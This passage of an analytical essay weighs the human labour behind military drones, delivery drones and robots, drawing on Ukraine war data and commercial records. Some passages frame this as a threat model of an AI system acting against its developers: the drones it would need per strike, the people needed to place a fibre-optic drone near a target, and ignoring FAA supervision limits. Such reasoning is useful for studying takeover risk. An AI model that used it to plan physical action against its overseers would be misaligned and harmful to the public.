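Official claims about the cost of killing one soldier fall near the bottom of the range or below it. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, put it at $878 in March 2026. By June the figure was $918, according to *Exclusive-Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026), though Reuters could not verify it.

Brovdi's June figure of $918 per casualty makes more sense if it includes only the drones that crews used against soldiers, as in the first row of the table. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) reports that the branch flew 1.7 million missions of all kinds in a year. If each of the 102,000 casualties cost $918, the branch spent about $94 million, or $55 a mission, which is far less than an FPV drone costs, even allowing for reconnaissance flights, from which the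 drone usually returns. Brovdi also seems to count killed and wounded alike. In October, nearly 24,000 of about 41,000 casualties were deaths, so the cost per death would have been about 1.7 times the cost per casualty.

An older estimate is far higher, at $20,000 per death. Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024) calculates it from a Ukrainian drone commander's 2024 statement that $100 million would pay for 5,000 lethal strikes. The estimate may include costs that the later figures omit.

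Sources also seem to define "mission" differently. UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026* reports that Syrskyi counted nearly 357,000 drone missions by all Ukrainian forces in April 2026. Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій* (2026) reports that crews logged more than 1.8 million mission results in September in a system called Mission Control. Flying is unlikely to have increased fivefold in five months while casualties stayed about the same, so Mission Control probably logs many tasks that Syrskyi's count omits. Dividing its total by September's casualties would give 55 missions per casualty instead of about ten.

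The Pentagon hopes to pay $2,300 for a small attack drone, and at that price nine would cost about $21,000. Even in Ukraine a drone isn't always the cheapest weapon, since Jajcay prices a mortar shell at less than $100.

### The dispute over whether drones transformed war

Some of the best-known sceptical arguments are older than most of these numbers. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, uses the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to argue that drones are vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare, and need support from other forces to be effective. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), the military scholar Stephen Biddle argued that the fighting in Ukraine looked a lot like the world wars. In his account, new weapons are deadly against troops in the open, but armies adapt by spreading out, digging in and hiding, so results change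 much less than the technology does.

Bronk accepts that small drones had become the main cause of Russian losses by 2025, but thinks their role is overstated. Minefields restricted where Russian troops could move, and artillery and missiles forced them to disperse. Without those weapons, Russian forces could have protected themselves against drones much more easily. Bronk also argues that Ukraine relied on drones partly because it was short of shells and soldiers, and that it was still slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in using them.

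Jajcay objects that other weapons could have done most of what the team's drones did. The large majority of the team's flights went to targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit. Fewer than one in ten did something that only an FPV drone could do. The repeat strikes also cast some doubt on the official counts, since DELTA might list a soldier already wounded by a mortar as a drone casualty.

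Later data partly address this. When Jajcay wrote, drones supposedly caused 60% to 70% of casualties, and in autumn 2026 their share was about 70% or higher. The numbers are also still rising. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) gives the Unmanned Systems Forces' count as 13,468 in September, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November. Brovdi told Reuters that drone units make up only 2.5% of Ukraine's armed forces but cause about a third of Russian losses. If that is roughly true, drones are doing more than duplicating the work of mortars.

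How armies behave on the battlefield is better evidence, because nobody earns points for it. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, described Ukraine's plan for a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, a strip along the front where drones make movement very dangerous. Rushton reports that the kill zone had reached 20 kilometres by September 2026. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russia had largely stopped using tanks and other heavy equipment in assaults. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute calls the overall change a "tactical warfare revolution".

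Bronk's point about lost ground is also dated. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that maps the front, estimates in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 1, 2026* that Russian forces seized or infiltrated about 30 square kilometres in June 2026, compared with 481 in June 2025. Syrskyi said Russia's losses in December 2025 roughly matched the number of soldiers it recruited that month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now destroy Russian troops faster than Putin can replace them*. In May 2026, *Russia warns war costs are ravaging its finances* (Ma, 2026) described Ukrainian "drone overmatch".

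But a front that hardly moves doesn't clearly favor either argument. Even in June 2025, when Russia advanced faster, it took less than 0.1% of Ukraine's territory. Believers in a drone revolution can say they would expect a slow front if drones make it deadly to cross open ground. Biddle can reply that machine guns and artillery did the same in the First World War. Drones have killed and wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, but so far neither army has been able to use those losses to take much land.

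One reason may be that both armies have drones. UNN reports that Russia plans to make 7.3 million strike drones in 2026 and is adding regiments, battalions and batteries to counter Ukraine's drones. Another is that holding ground means keeping people there, with food, shelter and some way to stop the enemy from walking in. A drone can make a village too dangerous to enter, but it can't search the cellars or govern the village.

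Drones therefore seem to have changed how soldiers fight the war, as the believers claim, though the sceptics seem to be right that they haven't decided it. The change in tactics matters more for physical leverage, because the threat of drones can make a Russian commander keep tanks 20 kilometres back even if the drones never fly.

### The army behind the drones

These records are good evidence about the hardware. A machine with no hands that costs about as much as a phone can reach a moving person or vehicle and do serious damage, even when the enemy is trying hard to stop it. It succeeds often enough that the cost per casualty is in the thousands of dollars. People directed these flights, although some newer drones have terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of the flight after a person has chosen the target.

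The records are much weaker evidence about what drones could do alone, because Ukraine never uses them that way. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes front-line units at 50% to 60% of their intended strength, and sectors where at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. That is about as close as any army has come to replacing infantry with machines. Even there, the drones operate alongside ground robots, sensor networks, minefields and artillery, and the soldiers are still needed.

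Most of the damage happens close to the army's own positions. Brovdi said in spring 2026 that his units hit soldiers at an average depth of no more than 1.5 kilometres beyond the front line (LB.ua, 2026). Crews can launch from nearby and get new drones from an organised supply system, and they know roughly where the enemy is. Someone with the same drones but no front line would have to find targets and move the drones within range, both in secret.

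It is therefore hard to say whether an AI system, or a person using one, would need more or fewer than nine drones for each success. There would be fewer jammers far from a war. If the flights that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming had succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been about 62% instead of 43%. But an operator far from a war would also have no reconnaissance units to find targets, no steady deliveries of replacements and no artillery to keep defenders under cover. Ukrainian crews earn points towards new drones when they score a hit, while a single success in a city would bring a police investigation.

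## The work people still do in a drone war

Drones have let Ukraine hold its front with fewer soldiers, but they have mostly moved people to war work farther back. Livingstone reports that analysts think the army is short of about 300,000 people, and that machines and the "skeleton crews that control them" now hold a growing share of the line. Each crew depends on other people to build, deliver, prepare and repair its drones. An AI system seeking the same results would need people or machines to do all of this work.

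| Stage in a drone's life | Who or what does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making parts | Mostly machines, which factory workers load, supervise and repair |
| Assembly | Mostly people |
| Transport to the front | People, with ground robots and cargo drones covering some of the last few kilometres |
| Preparation | People |
| Launch | People, although many autopilots can manage the take-off itself |
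| Piloting | Mostly people, while software keeps the drone level and sometimes flies the last stretch |
| Choosing the target | Nearly always people, but apparently software on some Russian drones |
| Repair | People |
| Resupplying the crew | People, with growing help from ground robots |

### Building and preparing the drones

More than 500 companies made Ukraine's 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, an average of about 25 drones a day each. At that scale, most companies are probably better off assembling drones by hand than on an automated production line, though the largest make far more than the average. If one person can assemble between two and ten drones a day, which is a guess, Ukraine would need between 2,000 and 9,000 full-time assemblers.

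Assembly can be very simple. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone that Russian volunteers and civilian engineers first built in garages from foam and plywood. The state later funded mass production. Early models reportedly cost about $300, and the best-equipped ones about $5,000. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and about 400 Lancets, which have similar capabilities but cost about $50,000 each.

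The parts are much harder to make locally. Ukraine's 4.5 million drones would have needed about 18 million motors if all of them were quadcopters. China is the main source of cheap small motors and batteries, and the Russian V2U attack drone contains Chinese ones. Bondar counts 705 components relevant to AI, such as processors, memory and sensors, in drones recovered from Russian forces. US companies supplied more than half of these, and Chinese companies less than 9%. A single Russian drone may therefore depend on both countries. China also bans the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier report by Bondar.

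China is also the world's largest producer of the optical fibre that some drones trail to avoid jamming. Crews can't normally reuse the fibre, and giving 100,000 drones 10 kilometres each would take a million kilometres.

When a drone reaches the front, people still have to charge it, check it and often fix it. About a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received couldn't take off. Fibre-optic drones also need their cable prepared and wound. *Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз* (2026), a report by the Russian military television channel Zvezda, features a soldier who specialises in this work.

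Automation also creates work. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module the size of a bar of soap. CSIS found that fitting it to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month because engineers have to adjust it by hand. Developers also have to keep retraining recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. The US drone maker Skydio sent teams to Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, after jamming defeated its earlier model.

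### What guidance software does in the field

Most guidance software in use is terminal guidance. The pilot flies until the target is visible on camera, confirms it and locks on. The software then tracks that part of the picture and steers the drone towards it, so the drone can continue its attack if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS reports that drones in combat can recognise a target from about a kilometre away on average.

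CSIS estimates that this kind of help raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews can then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree, since a crew needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit at a 15% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

But the estimate comes from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. It also compares guided drones with drones flown by fairly poor pilots. In the same interviews, soldiers said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30% to 50% of the time without help, in line with the 43% that Jajcay recorded. For a pilot who succeeds 43% of the time, 75% would be less than double. Guidance probably helps beginners most, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

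Crews may also use guidance on easier targets. CSIS notes that one widely used system works best against large targets, such as tanks and artillery, and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact spot.

Recent results suggest that the Unmanned Systems Forces as a whole haven't seen a gain this large. They hit 43 targets per 100 missions in October 2026, far fewer than they should have if most of their drones had guidance that worked 70% to 80% of the time. Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The share has probably grown since, but Russian forces have also had time to adapt.

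Russia seems to have gone further in making guidance standard. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of the Molniya has a basic form of it. The software tracks contrast and movement without identifying the object, so its usefulness depends on the operator's choice of target.

Some drones can also navigate without satellites, usually by tracking the ground with a camera. This used to work only at low altitude, where the camera can see plenty of detail. Skydio's drones could at first do it only below 30 metres, but the company later raised the limit to 300 metres. These drones can still reach an area when jamming blocks satellite signals, but somebody has to decide where to send them.

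In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls what exists now "task-level autonomy", meaning that software does particular jobs, such as tracking and terminal guidance, but not the whole mission. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, agrees that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

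### Drones that may choose their own targets

The best evidence that drones in this war select their own targets comes from wreckage. Ukrainian specialists examined V2U drones that their forces had intercepted in October and November 2025. They found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no modem or other equipment for communicating with an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

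"Likely" seems about right. The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was flying these drones after launch. But a drone without a radio could fly to a point somebody chose beforehand, so the case for independent target selection depends partly on the software and the drones' behavior. The wreckage can't show how reliably a V2U distinguishes a military vehicle from a civilian one.

The evidence that V2Us work together is weaker. Bondar describes a reported attack in May 2025 in which seven of them left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, so the drones in May probably did too, and an operator could have been involved. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise each other by sight, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

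Manufacturers' claims are a poor guide to what drones do in combat. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including one in which a large drone would direct up to ten smaller ones. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had used these swarms in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers couldn't confirm it either. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

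ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has a better record, but some of its claims are also doubtful. It published footage of a Lancet hitting a fast-moving Ukrainian sea drone, supposedly using advanced guidance. Ukrainian technical specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a person was steering. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature can take over on the final approach after the operator switches it on.

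In the most recent case, on 2 December 2026, Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring nearly 50. In NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says Ukraine was jamming both satellite navigation and radio control over the capital. He says the drones had to rely on their onboard systems to choose targets, so they hit the city more or less at random. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* gives the same explanation, but it cites the same adviser and so isn't independent confirmation.

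Other reporting makes the explanation more plausible. According to an investigation by the Ukrainian news site AIN and the research company Molfar, summarised in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Russia began work on autonomous guidance in 2023. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computers that anyone can buy for about $100. Russia increasingly uses such drones against Kyiv, according to Vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

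Still, a scattered pattern of hits is weaker evidence than a missing modem, because drones that lose their way also scatter. Not all Ukrainian officials describe the attacks as random. According to the same summary, Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions after a series of strikes damaged several embassies. Both accounts could be right if people in Russia chose the district and software selected the building within it.

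Russia may still be testing the technology. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia flies these drones by day to calibrate their guidance, then uses civilians' videos to see what they hit. A drone that hits a building more or less at random can still kill and frighten people, so even poor autonomy gives its owner some leverage. Such autonomy is much less useful to anyone who needs to stop a particular machine or reach a particular place. People still had to build, fuel and launch all 29 drones.

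### Why so many pilots now use a cable

While Russia has been removing operators from some drones, part of Ukraine's forces has moved toward drones that need them. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The figure probably comes from the Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, whose interview with LB.ua appears alongside the article.

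The cable carries commands out and pictures back, so the pilot keeps control until the end, even under heavy jamming. But it roughly doubles the price and adds weight, which leaves less capacity for everything else. Bondar argues that guidance software can give similar resistance to jamming without these drawbacks.

The National Guard's preference for cables suggests that commanders trust a pilot with a clear picture more than an algorithm. If the software were as good as its makers suggest, the Guard would have good reason to buy it instead. I give this preference more weight than a manufacturer's description, because units that choose badly lose drones and people.

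Distrust isn't the only possible explanation, however:

- Cables work for the whole flight. Terminal guidance helps only once the pilot has found a target, and a radio-controlled drone may meet jamming long before that.
- Cables have improved quickly. The soldier whom Zvezda interviewed said that 10 kilometres of fibre used to be a serious achievement, and that 50 is now possible.
- Fibre drones have other uses. 24 Kanal's *Україна знайшла нове застосування для дронів на оптоволокні* (2026) describes soldiers using them for ambushes and deception, which may call for a person's judgement.
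- Ukraine wants people to make the decision to attack. A commander could think that the software works and still want a pilot to be able to call off a strike.
- The points system for filmed hits may favour cables, which give a clear picture right up to impact. Nobody seems to have studied whether this affects which drones units choose.

Jamming probably explains most of the change, and distrust of software a smaller part. The figure covers only the National Guard. A drone can have both a cable and guidance software, so some of the 70% on cables may also use automation.

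Whatever the reason, the change has kept a pilot at the controls of most of the Guard's drones. An AI system could use the cable just as well as a pilot, but one in a distant data centre would need somebody to put a computer and a spool of fibre within a few tens of kilometres of the target.

### Ground robots

Ground robots do some of the most dangerous transport work. According to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026), the National Guard has used drones and ground robots to deliver nearly 6,200 tonnes of cargo, evacuate 499 soldiers, including some who had died, and set up 143,000 mines and other obstacles. The figures combine the work of drones and ground robots.

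Moving 6,200 tonnes at an average of 200 kilograms per load, which is generous for a small drone, would take 31,000 trips, each with somebody to load the machine and somebody to unload it. A wounded soldier usually needs help to get onto a robot, so evacuation is even harder to automate than delivery.

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and the surviving ones returned behind Ukrainian lines. According to CSIS, people controlled them remotely throughout. The attack kept soldiers out of the line of fire, but it is little evidence that the robots could have operated without human control.

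Driving is also harder to automate than flying. A drone at 50 metres has mostly empty air around it, while a ground robot has to deal with mud, craters, rubble and fallen trees. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to put autonomous navigation on ground vehicles.

Recovery and repair are the biggest difficulty for machines that are supposed to hold ground. A robot that throws a track in the open can't put it back on. Its operators have to abandon it, tow it with another robot or send people into an area that drones have made deadly. When a robot gets back, mechanics have to replace worn parts, charge its batteries and reload it. Even a ground robot cheap enough to lose needs regular maintenance or a steady supply of replacements if it has to hold a position for weeks.

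Ukraine's leaders want many more robots. Thomas reports that Fedorov, the former defence minister, has called for an "Army of Robots". So far, adding machine units has also created more work for people. In *Три хвилини на ціль* (Pivnenko, 2026), the National Guard's commander describes how the Guard went from individual drone crews to whole units, with more operators and better training, technical support and command.

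### How much labour is piloting

An FPV crew commonly has two to four people. One flies the drone, and the others navigate, watch for danger and prepare the next one. Many more people support them.

The size of Ukraine's drone branch gives a rough idea of the total. If Brovdi's figure of 2.5% of the armed forces refers to the Unmanned Systems Forces, and the armed forces have about 900,000 people, the branch has about 22,500. It flew 151,500 strike missions in October 2026, or nearly seven per person, so

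22,500 people × 31 days ÷ 151,500 flights ≈ 4.6 person-days per flight

This overstates the labour in one strike, because the branch also does reconnaissance and other work. But it leaves out everyone outside the branch, such as factory workers. Even if assembling a drone takes half a day, using it takes the army several times as much labour.

To see what automating the piloting would save, let L be the labour per flight and s the share of it that goes on piloting. If software does all of the piloting and nothing else changes, the labour per flight becomes

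(1 − s) × L

The software saves a fraction s of the labor per flight, however good it is. The same people could then make 1/(1 − s) times as many flights. Nobody has published a good measurement of s, so the values below are illustrative.

| What counts as piloting | Share of labour (s) | Extra flights from the same number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour at the controls, out of 4.6 ten-hour days | 1% | 1% |
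| One job in a crew of four, if half the branch serves in crews | 12.5% | 14% |
| One job in a crew of four, ignoring everyone else | 25% | 33% |
| One job in a crew of two, ignoring everyone else | 50% | 100% |

The second row is probably the most realistic for an army. The 1% in the first row is too low because pilots spend much of a shift waiting, and an army that no longer needed them would save that time too. The last two rows leave out too many people. The real saving would be a little smaller than s, because somebody has to install and update the software.

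Software can save much more labour by making each flight more likely to succeed. If the success rate is p, the labour per success is

(1 − s) × L ÷ p

On CSIS's estimates, raising the share of drones that hit their target from 15% to 75% would cut the labour per hit by 80%, even with a pilot on every flight. If the pilot accounts for 12.5% of the labour on each flight, removing the pilot as well would increase the saving to only 82.5%. For a crew that already succeeds 43% of the time, reaching 75% would save a little over 40%. Guidance software therefore saves much more labour by reducing the number of drones wasted than by replacing the pilot.

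Russia's plans also suggest that autonomy won't soon remove the need for people. Russia has probably fielded a drone that needs no pilot, yet Bondar reports that it expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030. That number seems to include civilian jobs, and governments often overestimate their need for workers. Even so, Russia probably wouldn't expect to need so many specialists if it thought drones would run themselves.

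An AI system that was an excellent pilot would therefore still need people, or other machines, for most of the labour. Not all of these people would need much skill, especially if the software did the difficult flying. Charging batteries and unpacking boxes are easier to learn than flying an FPV drone, and easier to hire for.

### The preparation behind Spiderweb

An army can spread the cost of depots, workshops and training over thousands of flights a day. It can't do this for a single attack far from the front, and Ukraine's Spiderweb operation shows how much preparation such an attack can take.

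On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack bombers at several air bases deep inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning. Some of the people who prepared it worked inside Russia, and Zelensky said they had left before the attack.

The drones were cheap compared with the bombers, so people often use Spiderweb as an example of how much damage expendable hardware can do. That damage can also require a lot of human work. Ukraine hasn't published how many people worked on the preparations, but it was probably more than ten. Ten people working full-time for 18 months, at 160 hours a month, would have spent 28,800 hours on them. If each of the 117 flights lasted half an hour, the pilots would have spent about 59 hours at the controls,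 or 0.2% of the total. Even if every pilot had also trained for a full month, training and flying together would have made up only about 39% of the labour.

Replacing all 117 pilots with software would have saved the SBU some training, but it would still have needed people in Russia, and they were the ones at risk of arrest by the Russian police.

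## How delivery drones and other commercial robots perform

Commercial records are a better guide than military ones to how little labour a drone flight can take. A delivery company has to pay its staff out of what customers will spend on a delivery, so it has a strong reason to use fewer people per flight, whereas an army can put a crew behind every drone if it has to. Delivery companies also don't have to deal with anyone jamming their aircraft or shooting at them.

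### One delivery from order to return

A US delivery by Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is fairly typical. A customer orders on a phone, and software checks the order's weight, the distance and the weather. A shop worker finds the item, packs it in a standard-shaped box and hangs the box on a stand in the car park. The drone hovers overhead, lowers a line and picks the box up.

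Software plans the route and keeps the drone away from other drones. A supervisor, who may be in another city, monitors several drones and can tell one to turn back or land, but doesn't normally steer. At the address, the drone hovers, lowers the box to the ground and releases it. The customer carries the box inside. The drone flies back to a pad that charges it through metal contacts, and eventually a technician inspects it and replaces worn parts. If the drone comes down anywhere other than its pad, someone has to retrieve it.

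The Chinese delivery company Meituan uses more people on some of its routes in Shenzhen. A runner collects meals from restaurants in a shopping centre and takes them to a launch site on the roof, where another worker loads the drone. The drone flies to a kiosk with lockers, and the customer walks there to pick up the meal.

A simple formula shows which of these jobs matter most. Let a be the minutes that staff spend packing and loading each order, m the minutes of maintenance per flight, f the length of the flight in minutes, and k the number of drones that one supervisor watches. Then

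labour per delivery = a + m + f/k

Suppose that packing and loading take four minutes, maintenance takes one and the flight takes ten. (These figures are invented.)

| Drones per supervisor | Minutes of labour per delivery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 |

Going from one drone per supervisor to 20 saves nine and a half minutes of labour per delivery, but going from 20 to 100 saves only another 24 seconds, because by then nearly all the labour is packing, loading and maintenance. The formula also depends on having enough orders to keep every drone busy. A supervisor who is allowed to watch 20 drones but has only three in the air costs as much per delivery as one who is allowed to watch three.

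Even if the true figure were an hour of work per delivery, it would be far below the 4.6 person-days per strike flight in Ukraine's drone branch, though that number also covers the branch's other work. A delivery drone comes back, flies the same few routes and lands on a prebuilt pad.

### Deliveries, accidents and costs

The delivery totals below come from the companies, because aviation regulators investigate accidents but don't audit these totals. They are somewhat old, so the current figures are probably higher.

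| Company | Deliveries reported | Largest load | Reach from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | Over 2 million by January 2026 | 1.8 kg (long-range model), 3.6 kg (hovering model) | About 100 km and 16 km |
| Wing | Over 750,000 by January 2026 | 1.1 kg (standard model), 2.3 kg (larger model) | About 10 km |
| Amazon Prime Air | No regular public total | 2.3 kg | About 12 km |
| Meituan | Over 450,000 by the end of 2024 | About 2.5 kg | A few kilometres on most routes |

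These drones can carry medicine, a meal or a phone, but not a week's shopping. Zipline's long-range model, which started out delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016, goes much farther than the others because it flies on wings and drops its load by parachute instead of hovering.

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. Records from the US National Transportation Safety Board show that faulty readings from a laser sensor in the rain led the software to treat each drone as already on the ground, so it cut the motors in mid-air. Amazon stopped its drone deliveries for about two months. In October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other, and the company paused flights there for a couple of days.

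Both accidents look like common-cause failures. If each flight independently had a one in 10,000 chance of crashing, the chance of two given flights both crashing would be one in 100 million. The Oregon drones had the same sensor and software version and flew in the same rain, while the Arizona drones flew the same route and met the same obstacle. A large fleet running the same software could lose many aircraft this way in one afternoon, whoever controlled it.

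Small drones can also cause more disruption than their size suggests. In 2022 a Wing drone accidentally came down on a power line near Brisbane, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity. Crews soon restored the supply.

Costs are less certain. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2023 that one drone delivery cost about $13.50 if each operator watched a single drone, and might cost about $2 if each could watch 20. Business Insider reported an internal Amazon forecast of $63 per package in 2025. Both could be right, since a company with few orders spreads the cost of its staff and buildings over few flights.

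### What a docking station removes

A docking station is a weatherproof box that houses a small drone. At a set time, or when someone sends a command, the lid opens and the drone takes off. When it returns, it uses its camera to find a printed marker on the landing pad and lands there. The station charges the battery through contacts or mechanically swaps it for a charged one, and the pictures go out over the internet. Police forces use such stations to get a camera to an emergency quickly, and companies use them to inspect power lines, mines and building sites.

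This removes nearly all the human work from an ordinary sensing flight. Nobody drives to the site, unpacks the drone or changes its battery. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small drones, has advertised a station that needs maintenance about once every six months. If the drone made ten flights a day and each visit took a technician four hours, maintenance would average about eight seconds per flight.

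People still have to do some work, though rarely. Someone has to choose the site, bolt the station down and connect it to power and the internet. Later, someone has to replace worn propellers and retrieve any drone that lands in a tree. The site's owner can also unplug the station.

Docks save less human work for delivery drones than for drones that only observe. Zipline's newer model docks and charges itself, but shop staff load it through a kind of hatch, and someone still has to pick the right item off the shelf. An AI system with access to a network of docked drones could observe for months with very little human help, but it would need a person at the loading point for every cargo flight.

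### Flights beyond the operator's sight

In the United States, the ordinary commercial rules, known as Part 107, require an operator to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time. A drone business makes little sense if a person must watch each aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants exceptions. The big delivery companies hold airline-style certificates with exemptions, some of which have let one Wing pilot watch a few dozen drones.

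The FAA is trying to replace these case-by-case approvals with a general rule, Part 108, but progress has been slow. Congress first told the agency to integrate drones into US airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A 2024 law gave the FAA until September of that year to propose a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, and it published the proposal in August 2025, nearly a year late. The deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on 3 December the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July.

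The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. There are exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this issue in January 2026. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

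Under the proposal, a delivery company with a permit, the simpler kind of approval, could have up to 100 active aircraft. A larger operator would need a certificate and closer oversight. The proposal set no single limit on how many drones one person may supervise.

Law does not seem to be the main thing holding drone delivery back. China has been more permissive than the US, and in 2025 its aviation regulator cleared Meituan to fly across the country, including at night. But Meituan's last reported delivery total was below that of Wing, a US company. Zipline has had the support of Rwanda's government since 2016, but its drones there have mostly carried blood, medicine and other urgent goods, not everyday shopping.

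I think the law is the tighter limit on how far US drones fly and how many each person watches, since companies already have aircraft that could do more. Cost and demand are the tighter limits on how many parcels go by air. Industry officials seem to expect this too, as Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that they see the new rule as only a starting point for commercial scale. Technical work also remains. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a second phase of the FAA's BEYOND programme will study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

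A company obeys a supervision limit because it could lose its certificate. An AI system acting against its developers' wishes, or a criminal using one, might ignore the limit, and the drones would fly just as well. Forecasts that treat legal limits as limits on the hardware will therefore underestimate what a lawbreaker could do with a working fleet, but only for the flying, since the drones would still have to be loaded. Drone registration and limits on purchases are a separate obstacle.

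### What robots can do without a person steering

Delivery drones are fairly easy robots to automate. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed a wider range of robots in *Where Autonomy Works*, for the research institute Epoch AI. For each of 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, they looked at the best robot available, whatever its shape. They asked how often it succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs and whether it copes with new places and objects. They then put each task into one of five categories.

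| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial deployment | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
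| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks are in the top two categories, compared with only one of the 11 others, warehouse picking. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking also ranks high because the owner can arrange the building around the robot.

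Even the successful robots need some human help. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods, calls a person when it can't handle an item. Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right place. One company's cleaning robots ran eight-hour shifts for six months, but people had to take over remotely in many unusual cases.

Slowness is a smaller problem, because robots could make up for some of it by working longer hours. In an hour-long demonstration, a humanoid robot made by Figure sorted packages at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. If it could keep up that pace for 20 hours a day, it would sort about 60% as many packages as a person working an eight-hour shift (20 ÷ 4 ÷ 8).

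The review supports the claim about cheap hardware in part, because machines that only need to move and observe already work outside the laboratory, while most that need to handle objects with dexterity don't. It offers weaker evidence that the hardware is cheap. The underwater vehicle that Rivière and Denain highlight costs $45,000, and they estimate that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000, so few owners would consider either expendable. Some of the reliability ratings are also inferences. The companies publish no failure rates, so the reviewers reason that customers wouldn't keep paying for a machine that often failed.

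The review probably understates what an AI system could do, because it leaves out robots that people control remotely, as well as those that follow a script. That makes sense for studying what robots can do by themselves. But if software is the bigger bottleneck, as Cotra thinks, a capable AI model might take the remote operator's place, and remote-controlled machines would then count as usable hardware too.

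Manipulation may also be improving faster than a review from February 2026 can show. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household challenges. He had expected tasks such as turning a key to need a sense of touch, but a robot from the company Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and simple grippers. A person steered the robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learned from the recordings. This counts against Lee's view that robots mainly lack sensitive hands.

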